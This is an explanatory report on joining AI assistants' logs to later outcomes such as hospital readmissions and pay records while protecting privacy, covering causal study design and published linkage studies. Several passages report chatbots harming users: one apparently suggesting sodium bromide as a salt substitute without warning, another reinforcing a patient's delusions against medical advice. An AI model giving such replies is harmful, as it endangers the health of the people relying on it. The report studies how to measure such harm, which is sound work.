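# Linking AI model outputs to real-world outcomes without pooling identifiable data

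## Who holds the outputs, who holds the outcomes, and why they are apart

Record linkage means deciding which records in two datasets belong to the same person. Medical researchers and statistical offices have long used it, for example to follow people from a vaccination list to hospital admissions. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it would join a record of what an AI system told someone to a record of what happened to that person afterwards, such as an emergency admission, a dismissal or a failed course. Without such a link, it is hard to establish whether the system's output did harm, and even harder to say how often. But different organisations usually hold the two records, and neither can simply send the other a file of names. Privacy-preserving record linkage methods match records using coded identifiers, so that the organisations do not show each other names or dates of birth.

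### From developer to register

Most AI assistants run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Several organisations may stand between the model and the person who reads its reply. A developer trains the model, and a host runs it on servers and receives the requests. An application developer builds the product that people see, and a deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses the product in its work.

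One company can fill several of these roles, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the application. Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it on its Azure servers. Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4, so language learners deal with Duolingo while their requests go on to a host.

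The person harmed may not be part of this chain. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) lists "affected people" separately from users. For example, a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects on an AI system's advice has no account with the system and may not know that the recruiter used it. The record of what happened next may also be outside the chain, with an insurer, a statistical office or a government register.

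| Party | Typically holds | Typically lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test results; logs only if it also hosts the model or the host passes them on | How other companies' products use the model |
| Host | Requests and replies, for as long as the contract allows | Who the end user is and what that person did next |
| Application developer | User accounts and patterns of use | Events outside the product |
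| Deployer | Records of its own patients, staff or students | Often the text of the conversation; events at other organisations |
| Register or insurer | Admissions, deaths, jobs or claims across many organisations | Any sign that an AI system played a part |

The *model provider* is the company that runs the model and holds the logs of its inputs and outputs, and it may not be the company that developed the model. Microsoft tells customers of its Foundry service that their prompts and the replies are not available to OpenAI or to the other developers whose models it offers on the same terms. For Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS's *Data retention* page describes a setting that customers control region by region, for a whole account or a single project. In one mode, AWS writes no request or reply to durable storage. In another, it keeps the data and shares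 them with the model's developer, and some models require that mode. An investigator who asks OpenAI for a hospital's logs may therefore be asking a company that never had them. On Bedrock, the logs may not exist because the customer turned storage off before anyone thought of studying harm.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scatter the records further. When a business runs one on rented cloud servers, a host still receives the usage data. But Stein and colleagues note that companies and private citizens could also run these models on their own hardware, which would leave no central log to request. That is a serious gap for a national study, though it might help a study of one hospital, since a hospital that runs the model itself can hold both the conversations and the admissions records.

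### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues divide the information people would need into three kinds. Model integration and usage information covers which applications and industries use a model. They give the US Census Bureau's survey of AI use by businesses as an example. Application usage information covers how people use a product in context and comes from logs, user feedback and field tests. Impact and incident information covers adverse events, near misses and wider effects on society, and might come from incident reports, surveys of affected people or employment statistics.

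They argue that governments should get these connected, so that evidence of harm can be traced to the use that produced it and lead to a remedy. Their example is drug safety. The US Food and Drug Administration monitors the effects of medicines across the population, linked to the observations of individual doctors, and can add a warning label or take a drug off the market.

Many of the data points that Stein and colleagues suggest governments request are totals, such as the volume of requests by industry or region. Totals are easier to share, and a regulator can compare them with other totals. For example, Stein and colleagues propose comparing economic outcomes with regional AI use. But totals cannot show whether AI use harmed individuals. If readmissions rise fastest in the regions where most patients use an AI assistant, the readmitted patients may still be the ones who never used it.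 To find out, someone has to link each patient's AI use to that patient's outcome.

### What each side can see alone

Anthropic's research on its assistant Claude shows how much a model provider can learn from conversations alone. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, but could not directly confirm harm because it had only snapshots of people's interactions. The closest it came to outcomes was in chats where users reported having sent a message that Claude had drafted, and sometimes regretting it. It had no such evidence for users who sent a message but never mentioned it.

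*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the paper behind the study, lists examining each conversation in isolation as a limitation, because judging whether users act on advice requires context from several conversations. Longer histories would help but would still contain only what people chose to type.

Shopping presents the same difficulty. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites a July 2026 survey of 2,338 US adults, in which 57.51% of those who used AI at least occasionally reported buying something on a chatbot's recommendation. That figure is self-reported and does not isolate any one assistant. The study itself uses conversations without transaction data, so when a user does not react to advice, it counts the reaction as unobserved rather than as a purchase or a refusal.

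Hospitals, by contrast, hold the outcomes but not the outputs. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department fearing that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L (the upper limit of the reference range is 7.3), and he spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors had no access to the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, the reply included bromide and gave no specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't show what he had read.

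Clinicians sometimes see the chatbot's outputs too. Shah and Morrin (2026) had excerpts from the conversations of the patient they describe in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. In these excerpts, the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. But neither report shows how many people received similar replies and came to no harm, so neither can establish how often such replies are followed by harm.

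In the bromide case, the doctors also had no record of the model version and could only infer from the dates that the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. The *exposure*, meaning the contact with an AI system whose effect someone wants to measure, includes the system's version as well as the words on the screen. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and standard access were generally not enough to verify that the company was serving the model an evaluator had tested. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that upstream vendors may keep patching or retraining a system after a deployer starts using it, and recommends records that link outputs to the decisions they influenced. Without a reliable date and version, a study could combine the effects of two different systems into one estimate.

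Hospitals could in principle do more of this work themselves. *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, says that measuring whether patients benefit from an AI tool requires linking its predictions to later clinical events, but that most health systems lack the staff and money to monitor comprehensively. Its example is a model for predicting heart failure readmissions that passed the usual statistical test because it ranked patients reasonably well by risk. Most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted, which the oversight committee learned by asking how often flagged patients came back. Unlike a readmission prediction, free-text advice from an assistant has no obvious event to check against until somebody decides what harm to look for.

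### Why the records stay apart

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the reasons practitioners give. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers for the report, also known as NIST AI 800-4.

The report lists an "immature information sharing ecosystem" among the gaps. Workshop participants did not know what they should report up the supply chain to developers, what information should go down to deployers, or in which circumstances. According to work that the report cites, a developer does not learn how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customer, and passes the information on. Participants also saw little incentive to report incidents and noted that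 much of the relevant information is proprietary. Privacy promises to business customers and the law on personal data can prevent companies from sharing logs even when both sides are willing.

The report treats the loss of privacy as a harm of monitoring in its own right. Even with names removed from a log, timestamps and details of activity could let a third party work out who the user was. Linkage can require some of these same details. For example, researchers studying what happened within a month of a conversation need to know when it took place.

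Rao and colleagues limited their scope, "for tractability", to measuring an AI system and the components it immediately interacts with, leaving out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. Readmissions, dismissals and exam results lie at or beyond the edge of that scope. The findings are also qualitative, so they are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult but weaker evidence of how common each difficulty is. Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, and the report gives no measure of how often a request for data fails. It puts total attendance above 250, although the figures it lists for the three workshops add up to 216.

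Public disclosure does not fill the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose, and the use and impact of models after release were among the subjects on which they disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added new companies.

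Even when a provider lets outsiders study its logs, it may do so in a form that prevents linkage. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluator METR study samples of about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the researchers received only summaries and counts for groups of conversations. One of the company's criteria for release was that nobody could match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere. This is a sensible rule for publication, but it also prevents anyone from joining the released data to a hospital record. The pilot excluded data from business customers and from developers who build on Claude, which is where a hospital's own assistant would normally appear.

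*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google staff, divides the work after release between developers, who track the product's stability, and the organisations that adopt it, which look after safety in the clinic. The researchers would like monitoring to eventually cover health outcomes, but warn that data silos may prevent it.

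### An invented case

In this invented case, a hospital group offers patients who are going home an assistant on their phones that answers questions about medicines, wounds and whether a new symptom needs attention. An outside model provider runs the assistant on its own model and keeps the conversations and the name, date of birth and postcode that each patient typed in at sign-up. Nobody thought to ask for the hospital number. To protect patients' privacy, the group agreed not to receive the text of the conversations.

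Some of the group's doctors now suspect that the assistant too often tells patients to wait, and that these patients come back sicker. The doctors want to know whether its advice raised emergency readmissions within 30 days of discharge, compared with what would have happened without it. The provider can find every conversation in which the assistant advised waiting, but it does not know who was readmitted. The group knows only who returned to its own hospitals. If a patient is readmitted to a hospital outside the group, only a regional register is likely to show both the discharge and the new admission. The group and the register are *outcome holders* because they keep the records of what later happened to people.

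With no shared number, the match has to use *quasi-identifiers*, details such as a name, birth date or postcode that narrow down who someone is without being unique to them. The *payload data* are what the analysts want to study once the match is done. Here they would include a label such as "advised waiting" from the provider and the date and cause of the readmission from the hospital.

Suppose the group replaces every name in its file with a code and locks away the key. The file now contains *pseudonymised data*, which someone with the key or enough other information could still trace to a person. An 83-year-old woman from a small village, admitted on a date her neighbours remember, may be easy to identify without her name.

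Matching on such details also goes wrong in two ways. A *false match* joins records that belong to different people, for instance two women called Anna Berg with the same birthday. An evaluator could then blame the assistant for the readmission of someone who never used it. A *missed match* leaves two records of one person unjoined, perhaps because Anna Berg signed up as Annie and has since moved house. A patient who followed the assistant's advice and came back by ambulance could then look like one who stayed well.

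## Stating the harm as a causal question

The hospital group's doctors suspect that the assistant's advice to wait is causing patients to come back sicker. Before they ask the provider for any logs, they need to restate that suspicion as a comparison between the readmission rate with the assistant and the rate without it. Which records they need depends on how they define the comparison, and under some definitions they don't need the provider's conversations.

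### The outcome nobody observes

Let Y be 1 if a patient has an emergency readmission within 30 days of discharge, and 0 otherwise. Every patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with the exposure, and Y(0), the outcome the same patient would have without it. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average over the whole population is

average causal effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

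where E stands for the average. Since Y is always 0 or 1, both averages are readmission rates. *The role of causal inference in health services research II* defines the effect of an intervention on readmissions in the same way, as a risk difference. If 12% of patients would come back with the assistant and 10% without it, the effect is 2 percentage points, or 20 extra readmissions per 1,000 patients.

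Anna Berg either had the assistant or did not, so only one of her two possible outcomes happened. In 1986, Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *Causal Inference* (2025) treats it as a problem of missing data. A perfect join between the provider's log and the regional register would show that the assistant told Anna to wait and that she came back nine days later, but not whether she would have come back anyway. The evaluators have to use people who resemble her to estimate what would have happened without the assistant.

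The average effect is easier to estimate than the effect on any one patient. *Semiparametric Inference for Partially Identifiable Data Fusion Estimands via Double Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the average depends only on the distribution of outcomes in each group. Two readmission rates are therefore enough if the groups are comparable. But an average can hide harm, since an assistant that causes three readmissions per 100 patients and prevents three others has an average effect of zero. Separate results by age or diagnosis might reveal some of this harm, though no join could identify the six patients.

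### Who, what, when and compared with whom

Epidemiologists often define these terms by describing a *target trial*, the randomised trial they would run if they could. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts: who is eligible, which treatment strategies to compare, how people are assigned to each, when follow-up starts and ends, which outcome to measure, and which contrast to estimate. Epidemiologists then arrange existing data to match this design.

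For an AI system, the treatment strategy needs the most care, because "exposed to the assistant" can mean at least four things.

| Exposure | Compared with | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Access: the hospital offered the assistant | Similar patients who had no offer | The hospital's list of wards, patients and start dates |
| Use: the patient sent at least one message | Similar patients who sent none | The provider's accounts, or a sign-up list at the hospital |
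| Output: the assistant advised waiting | Patients with similar symptoms whom it told to seek care | Individual conversations |
| Version: the patient had access after a model update | Patients who had access before it, allowing for other changes over time | The provider's dated record of updates, plus the hospital's list |

The effect of having access to a model can differ greatly from the effect of using it. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered outpatients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments, and patients used it before 17.1% of the visits that came with an offer. The offer lowered return visits within two weeks by 1.2 percentage points. If an offer affects patients only through use, then use lowered return visits by about 7 points (1.2 divided by 0.171) among patients who take up an offer. The estimate was only marginally significant,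 and they caution that patients may have sought less care rather than become healthier.

That caution applies to readmissions too. A patient who follows advice to wait and dies at home is never readmitted, so the doctors should count deaths as well. The choice of outcome can also change the conclusion. *Effect of Implementing Discharge Readiness Assessment in Adult Medical-Surgical Units* reports a randomised trial that did not involve AI. On hospital units with low readmission rates, one form of the assessment raised 30-day readmissions by 2.6 points, which would look mostly harmful on its own, but emergency department visits and observation stays fell by 2.33 points.

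The start date matters because eligibility, exposure and follow-up should all begin together. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias because these did not begin together. In one well-known case, researchers found less heart disease among women already taking hormone therapy than among women who were not, but a later randomised trial found that the therapy increased heart disease. Women whom the therapy had harmed early were less likely to be among the users when follow-up began in the observational study. When other researchers reanalysed that study's data, comparing women who started the therapy with women who did not, they found a raised risk similar to the trial's.

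The doctors could make the same mistake by including patients who had already used the assistant without trouble after an earlier discharge. They could make a different mistake by counting patients as users only if they opened it on at least five days. A patient readmitted on day three cannot meet that rule and is counted as a non-user, which makes the assistant look protective. Epidemiologists call the period in which a user cannot have the outcome *immortal time*. In a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer that Hansford and colleagues describe, an analysis with this flaw gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which looked like a large benefit. A sound design on the same question gave 1.12, with a confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.28, which is consistent with no effect.

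### Why users differ from non-users

Even when the dates are right, patients open the assistant for reasons that also affect their health. Suppose that 20% of frail patients and 5% of other patients are readmitted within 30 days, whatever the assistant tells them. If half of users but only a fifth of non-users are frail, 12.5% of users are readmitted, compared with 8% of non-users. An assistant with no effect would therefore appear to cause 4.5 extra readmissions per 100 patients. This is *confounding*, because frailty influences both the exposure and the outcome. In *reverse causation*, the outcome or its early signs influence the exposure. For example, an infected wound may lead a patient to open the assistant on day five and go to the emergency department on day six.

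Mental health research shows how hard it is to tell whether AI use causes harm or is only associated with it. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that the odds of at least moderate depression were about 30% higher among those who used AI daily. The association remained after they adjusted for age, income, education and other demographic details, and accounting for social media use did not change it. But they asked about use and symptoms at the same time, and they write that their results fit equally well with depression leading people to use AI more, or with neither causing the other.

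Following people over time helps to establish the order of events. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. One study of dependence can't establish the effects of ordinary use, but its findings make it unsafe to assume that a link between heavy use and depression reflects harm from AI. Joining chatbot logs to psychiatric records would not by itself remove this ambiguity.

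### Exposure without use

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from research on air pollution. *Personal* exposure is direct, voluntary use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. *Ambient* exposure comes from systems that affect people whether or not they choose to use AI, such as an algorithm that orders an emergency department's queue or decides an insurance claim. A patient who never opens the hospital's assistant may still wait longer because of a triage algorithm, and there is no log of her conversations to request.

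They also set out four roles that AI can play in a causal model:

- As an *exposure*, AI affects health directly, as when daily use of a companion chatbot changes a teenager's risk of depression.
- As a *confounder*, it influences both the thing under study and the outcome. A study of social media and depression can go wrong if it ignores the algorithms that choose what people see.
- As a *mediator*, it carries the effect of something else. Income may determine who has the better AI tools, and so who gets better health information.
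- As an *effect modifier*, it changes the strength of another relationship, for instance if decision support makes a doctor's inexperience matter less for diagnosis.

Parikh and colleagues describe the last two as hypotheses that still need direct evidence. A variable's role affects the analysis. Researchers adjust for confounders, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect they want to measure.

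Their worked example asks whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis. The researchers would measure use over 12 months through self-reports and automatic logs of app use. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, identified by a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. They would adjust for earlier mental health, socioeconomic status, social media use and relationships with peers, using methods for an exposure that varies over time. Adolescents prone to depression may seek out chatbots, and chatbot use may contribute to depression by displacing sleep or time with friends, so the two explanations would be hard to separate. The design does not specify which levels of use to compare, such as an hour a day against none. The study could be done without a provider's records because app-usage logs show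 how long someone used a chatbot, though they would not show the chatbot's replies to a distressed teenager.

Standard methods also assume that one person's exposure does not affect another person's outcome and that everyone in the exposed group receives the same thing. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI breaks both assumptions. *Interference* between people could occur on a ward if nurses shorten their discharge talks because patients have the app. Patients who never open it may then suffer too, and a comparison within the ward would understate the harm. Chen and colleagues looked for interference by also randomising doctors. Patients without access fared the same whether or not their doctor was seeing others who had it. But patients had used the chatbot before only about one in twelve visits to those doctors, so the result is weak evidence about a hospital where most patients use one.

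The second assumption fails because the system adapts its replies to each user and developers update models between measurements. The doctors could define the exposure as access to the assistant as it worked that summer. This gives a meaningful average effect across its replies and versions, but the next version might be safer or more dangerous.

Provider data have a more basic gap, since they cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. They use a survey of 1,163 US adults, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among those without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Non-users therefore differ from users in ways that also matter for health. Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative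 survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

### Accurate and harmful at once

A hospital that checks whether a system's predictions still come true can miss serious harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from tumour growth, because patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit.

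Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treats everyone, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. When it stops treating fast-growing tumours, only 20 of the second group survive, and the first group's result stays the same. Overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. The usual accuracy measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because using the model has lowered survival in the group that was already less likely to survive.

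Van Amsterdam and colleagues examine eight combinations of outcome, earlier treatment policy and change in AUC. A rising AUC accompanies harm in two of them and benefit in two, and the same is true of a falling AUC. The heart failure model whose flagged patients mostly stayed out of hospital could therefore have predicted poorly or prompted care that kept them well. The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. It shows that accuracy is not a safe substitute for outcomes, but it doesn't show how often hospitals run into the problem.

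Checking *calibration* (whether predicted risks match observed rates) would flag a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model had predicted 40 survivors among patients with fast-growing tumours and the centre saw 20. But a model that improves care also loses calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model stays calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference.

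Withholding treatment can also remove the evidence that would expose the mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that rules out an artificial lung for patients with a low predicted chance of survival. If the technology improves, the hospital may not find out, because it no longer tries the treatment on those patients.

Measuring survival before and after the model was introduced would have caught the drop from 50% to 40%. But van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies may change at the same time, and that outcomes may already be getting better or worse. *Impact of the Medicare hospital readmissions reduction program on vulnerable populations* shows how much such changes can distort a before-and-after comparison. After a US programme to reduce readmissions began, the readmission rate among heart attack patients fell by 1.8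 percentage points, from 17.4% to 15.6%. Over the same period, it fell by 0.5 points in a comparison group of patients with gastrointestinal conditions. Subtracting one change from the other, a method called *difference-in-differences*, gives an estimated programme effect of 1.3 points. This estimate is right only if the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

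### Which designs need the provider's logs

**Randomised access.** The hospital group could offer the assistant on a randomly chosen half of its wards and compare readmissions and deaths between the two halves. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider randomising caregivers' access to a prediction model the best test of whether deploying it is safe. The group knows which wards had the assistant and the regional register records who was readmitted, so the evaluators need nothing from the provider to measure the effect of access. They may still have to link the group's discharge list to the register, but both are health records.

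To estimate the effect of use, they could also ask the provider what share of patients on each set of wards used the assistant, and divide as in the Chinese trial. This estimate would be wrong if the offer itself changed care, for example through those shorter discharge talks. Low take-up also makes harm hard to detect. If 17% of patients use the assistant, detecting a given effect on users takes roughly 34 times as many patients as it would if everyone used it.

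In a **staggered roll-out**, wards receive the assistant in different months. Evaluators can compare wards that have it with those still waiting, and subtract the differences that existed before. They need the start dates and the register, but no individual logs. The comparison is most convincing when the group draws the order by lot, because if the keenest wards go first, they may have been improving faster anyway. Evaluators can use a model update in a similar way. Parikh and colleagues suggest studying what happens when a platform changes its safety filters. Evaluators could compare the change in readmissions on wards with the assistant to the change on wards without it. The provider would only need to give them a reliable date for the update.

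In a group-level comparison, the provider supplies totals, such as the number of users discharged from each hospital each month, and the evaluators compare them with readmission rates. The provider shares no individual logs, but Stein and colleagues warn that companies may consider usage figures by region or sector commercially sensitive. For ambient exposure, such as a triage algorithm that covers every patient in a hospital, a comparison between hospitals or periods may be the only one available. For an assistant that patients choose to use, the evidence is weak because hospitals with many users differ in other ways, and the readmitted patients may not be the ones who used it. The evidence is stronger when a roll-out or an update, rather than patients' own choices, created the differences in use.

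In a matched cohort, evaluators pair each exposed patient with a similar unexposed one. If the exposure is use of the assistant, they need to know who used it but not what it told them, so a sign-up list at the hospital would be enough. Without such a list, they need names or codes from the provider. Linkage can also add details that make the pairs more alike (Robach, Hof and van de Wiel, 2026, *Causal Record Linkage*), but linkage errors create biases of their own.

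The doctors suspect a particular reply, and testing that suspicion with a matched cohort requires the individual conversations. Follow-up would start when a patient reports a new symptom to the assistant, and the study would compare patients it told to wait with patients it told to seek care. Non-users can't serve as the comparison group because they sent no message to mark the start of follow-up. Randomising access to the assistant would not isolate the effect of the reply either, because patients offered access could also receive its other answers.

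The assistant's advice is easier to study than a doctor's in one respect. A doctor may send a patient to hospital because she looks pale, and no record may mention it. If the assistant sees only what the patient typed and a few account details, evaluators with the same information can adjust for everything that influenced its advice. They would still need cases in which similar messages received different advice, perhaps because the model's replies vary at random or because the provider changed the model version. They would also have to link the readmission record to the patient's description of her symptoms, which is among the most sensitive material the provider holds, or to a very good summary of it.

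## Published studies that joined AI use to outcomes

A limited search found no 2026 study that joined a leading AI provider's own logs to health or register outcomes from another organisation, and the best-known earlier studies did not do this either. But researchers have done most parts of this work separately. They have joined a provider's logs to users' occupations, survey answers to conversations, and workers' reports of their AI use to their pay records. In one network of clinics, the AI tool ran inside the patient record, so little linking was needed.

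### A clean room for logs and job records

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, joined OpenAI's logs to data from outside the company. Six of the seven researchers had posts at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people with different jobs and levels of education use ChatGPT, and they worked in a *data clean room*, a controlled environment that joins two parties' data and releases only approved aggregate results. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* summarises the arrangement, which had five steps:

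1. Software stripped identifying details from the messages.
2. Language models sorted each message into categories, such as whether it was for paid work. No member of the research team saw the messages themselves.
3. An outside vendor held the data on jobs and education, for a matched sample of about 130,000 users.
4. The researchers sent queries to the clean room, which ran only those approved in advance and returned only totals.
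5. The researchers reported no results for groups of fewer than 100 users.

According to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a blog post on the paper, 57% of messages from users in computer-related occupations were about work, compared with 40% from users in non-professional occupations. The share was 48% for people with some graduate education and 37% for those without a bachelor's degree, though adjusting for other characteristics roughly halved the differences by education.

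The study measured no later outcome and no harm, because people usually have their degree and occupation before the conversation starts. It does show that a provider can join its logs to an outside party's file without giving its researchers individual records. The sample includes only people the vendor could match, who are unlikely to be typical of all ChatGPT users, and a study of harm would have the same weakness.

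A minimum group size would also be a bigger problem in a study of harm. Suppose the hospital group used a clean room that withheld every count below 100, and 12% of patients advised to wait were readmitted within 30 days. The evaluators would see the number of readmissions only if at least 834 patients had received that advice. For an outcome that affects 1% of patients, they would need 10,000 patients.

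Anthropic's 2026 pilot, described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), gave outside researchers more freedom to choose their questions but no data on outcomes. They wrote the questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. The Stanford group's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), covers 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May. In over half, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, and they were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Nobody could check how that guidance turned out. Each study in the pilot drew its own random sample, and the programme had not supported research that follows users over time.

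The pilot also exposed a problem for any study that uses labels in place of text. If the hospital group's provider labels each conversation with terms such as "advised waiting" and shares only the labels, the evaluators depend on a model having read the conversations correctly. In an early test, the Stanford researchers coded ten public conversations by hand for each of their questions, and labels from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the hand coding 56% of the time. Anthropic also warns that requiring Claude to name a problem in every conversation will lead it to report problems where there were none. It advises against drawing conclusions about harm from such labels and recommends giving the model a "nothing notable" option.

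### Asking users to take part

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab collected outcomes from users themselves. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) began by surveying people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets them talk to the model aloud. Some were among the heaviest users of voice mode, and others came from a random sample. The survey appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and had 11 questions, including whether the user considered ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI linked the 4,076 replies to its internal user identifiers, which let it compare a user's answers with the labels that automated classifiers had given that user's conversations.

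That comparison included only about 400 people, because it required a completed survey and a history mostly in English. People who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection or sought support in their conversations more often. This is useful evidence that the labels reflect something real, but it is limited as evidence about harm, since the survey asked how people felt about ChatGPT at one point in time. Phang and colleagues also note that they knew too little about users' lives to separate the model's influence from that of outside events.

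*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports their second study, a randomised trial, in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the study. Participants agreed to the analysis of their individual data and received a new ChatGPT account, which they had to use for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers therefore knew which conversations went with which questionnaire.

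The trial had nine groups, one for each combination of chatbot mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and assigned topic (personal, non-personal or no set topic). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The researchers also ran their classifiers over the participants' 31,857 conversations from the month.

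After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people in the voice groups were slightly less lonely at the end than people in the text groups (regression coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one). They were also less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those with no set topic, but less dependent.

Random assignment makes these comparisons stronger than any in the survey, but adjusting for time spent with the chatbot weakens them. Participants in the text groups spent 4.35 minutes a day with it, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. If a more engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, adjusting for time removes part of that harm from the estimate. The starting measurements of dependence and problematic use also came from the end of the first week, when the chatbot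 might already have affected both.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with less contact with other people. This result would matter most to a regulator, but it is the least secure, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot and lonely people may talk to it more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether having a chatbot makes people lonelier than having none. Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

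More than 60% of the people recruited did not complete the trial. If people upset by the chatbot were the most likely to leave, the results would omit some of the harm. A hospital admission would still appear in a register after someone stopped answering questionnaires, which is one reason to use outcome data from sources outside the trial.

### Danish pay records and American payrolls

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had excellent outcome records but no provider logs. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark holds monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation for every job in the country. It selected people from these registers by their de-identified social security numbers and invited them through the digital mailbox that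 every Dane has. Each reply could therefore be linked directly to the person's pay record without matching on names or birthdays.

The researchers invited 115,000 workers in each of two rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete replies each time. They then compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Two years after the launch, the estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or workers who reported large productivity gains.

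Humlum and Vestergaard's estimate of possible economic harm is causal if AI users' pay would otherwise have moved in step with non-users' pay. They checked whether the two groups' pay had followed similar paths before ChatGPT. They also repeated the analysis using only the differences in use that came from employers' policies, which depend less on a worker's own ambition or skill, and reached the same conclusion. Roughly four in five people did not reply, so they randomly varied the incentives for taking part to see whether reluctant participants differed from keen ones, and their findings held up.

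This design could still miss some kinds of harm. If chatbots lowered pay across a whole occupation, users and non-users would both earn less, and comparing them would not reveal the loss. An average effect near zero could also hide losses for some workers and gains for others, although the researchers found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations.

Humlum and Vestergaard relied on workers' own reports of their chatbot use. Workers may misremember how often they used a chatbot, and a survey cannot recover what the chatbot told them. But a provider's logs might have been worse for the question they asked, because their survey covers every brand of chatbot and includes non-users, whom a provider's logs leave out. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) names representing the entire labour market as the main advantage of labour force surveys and administrative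 data. The Danish study has that advantage only within its 11 occupations.

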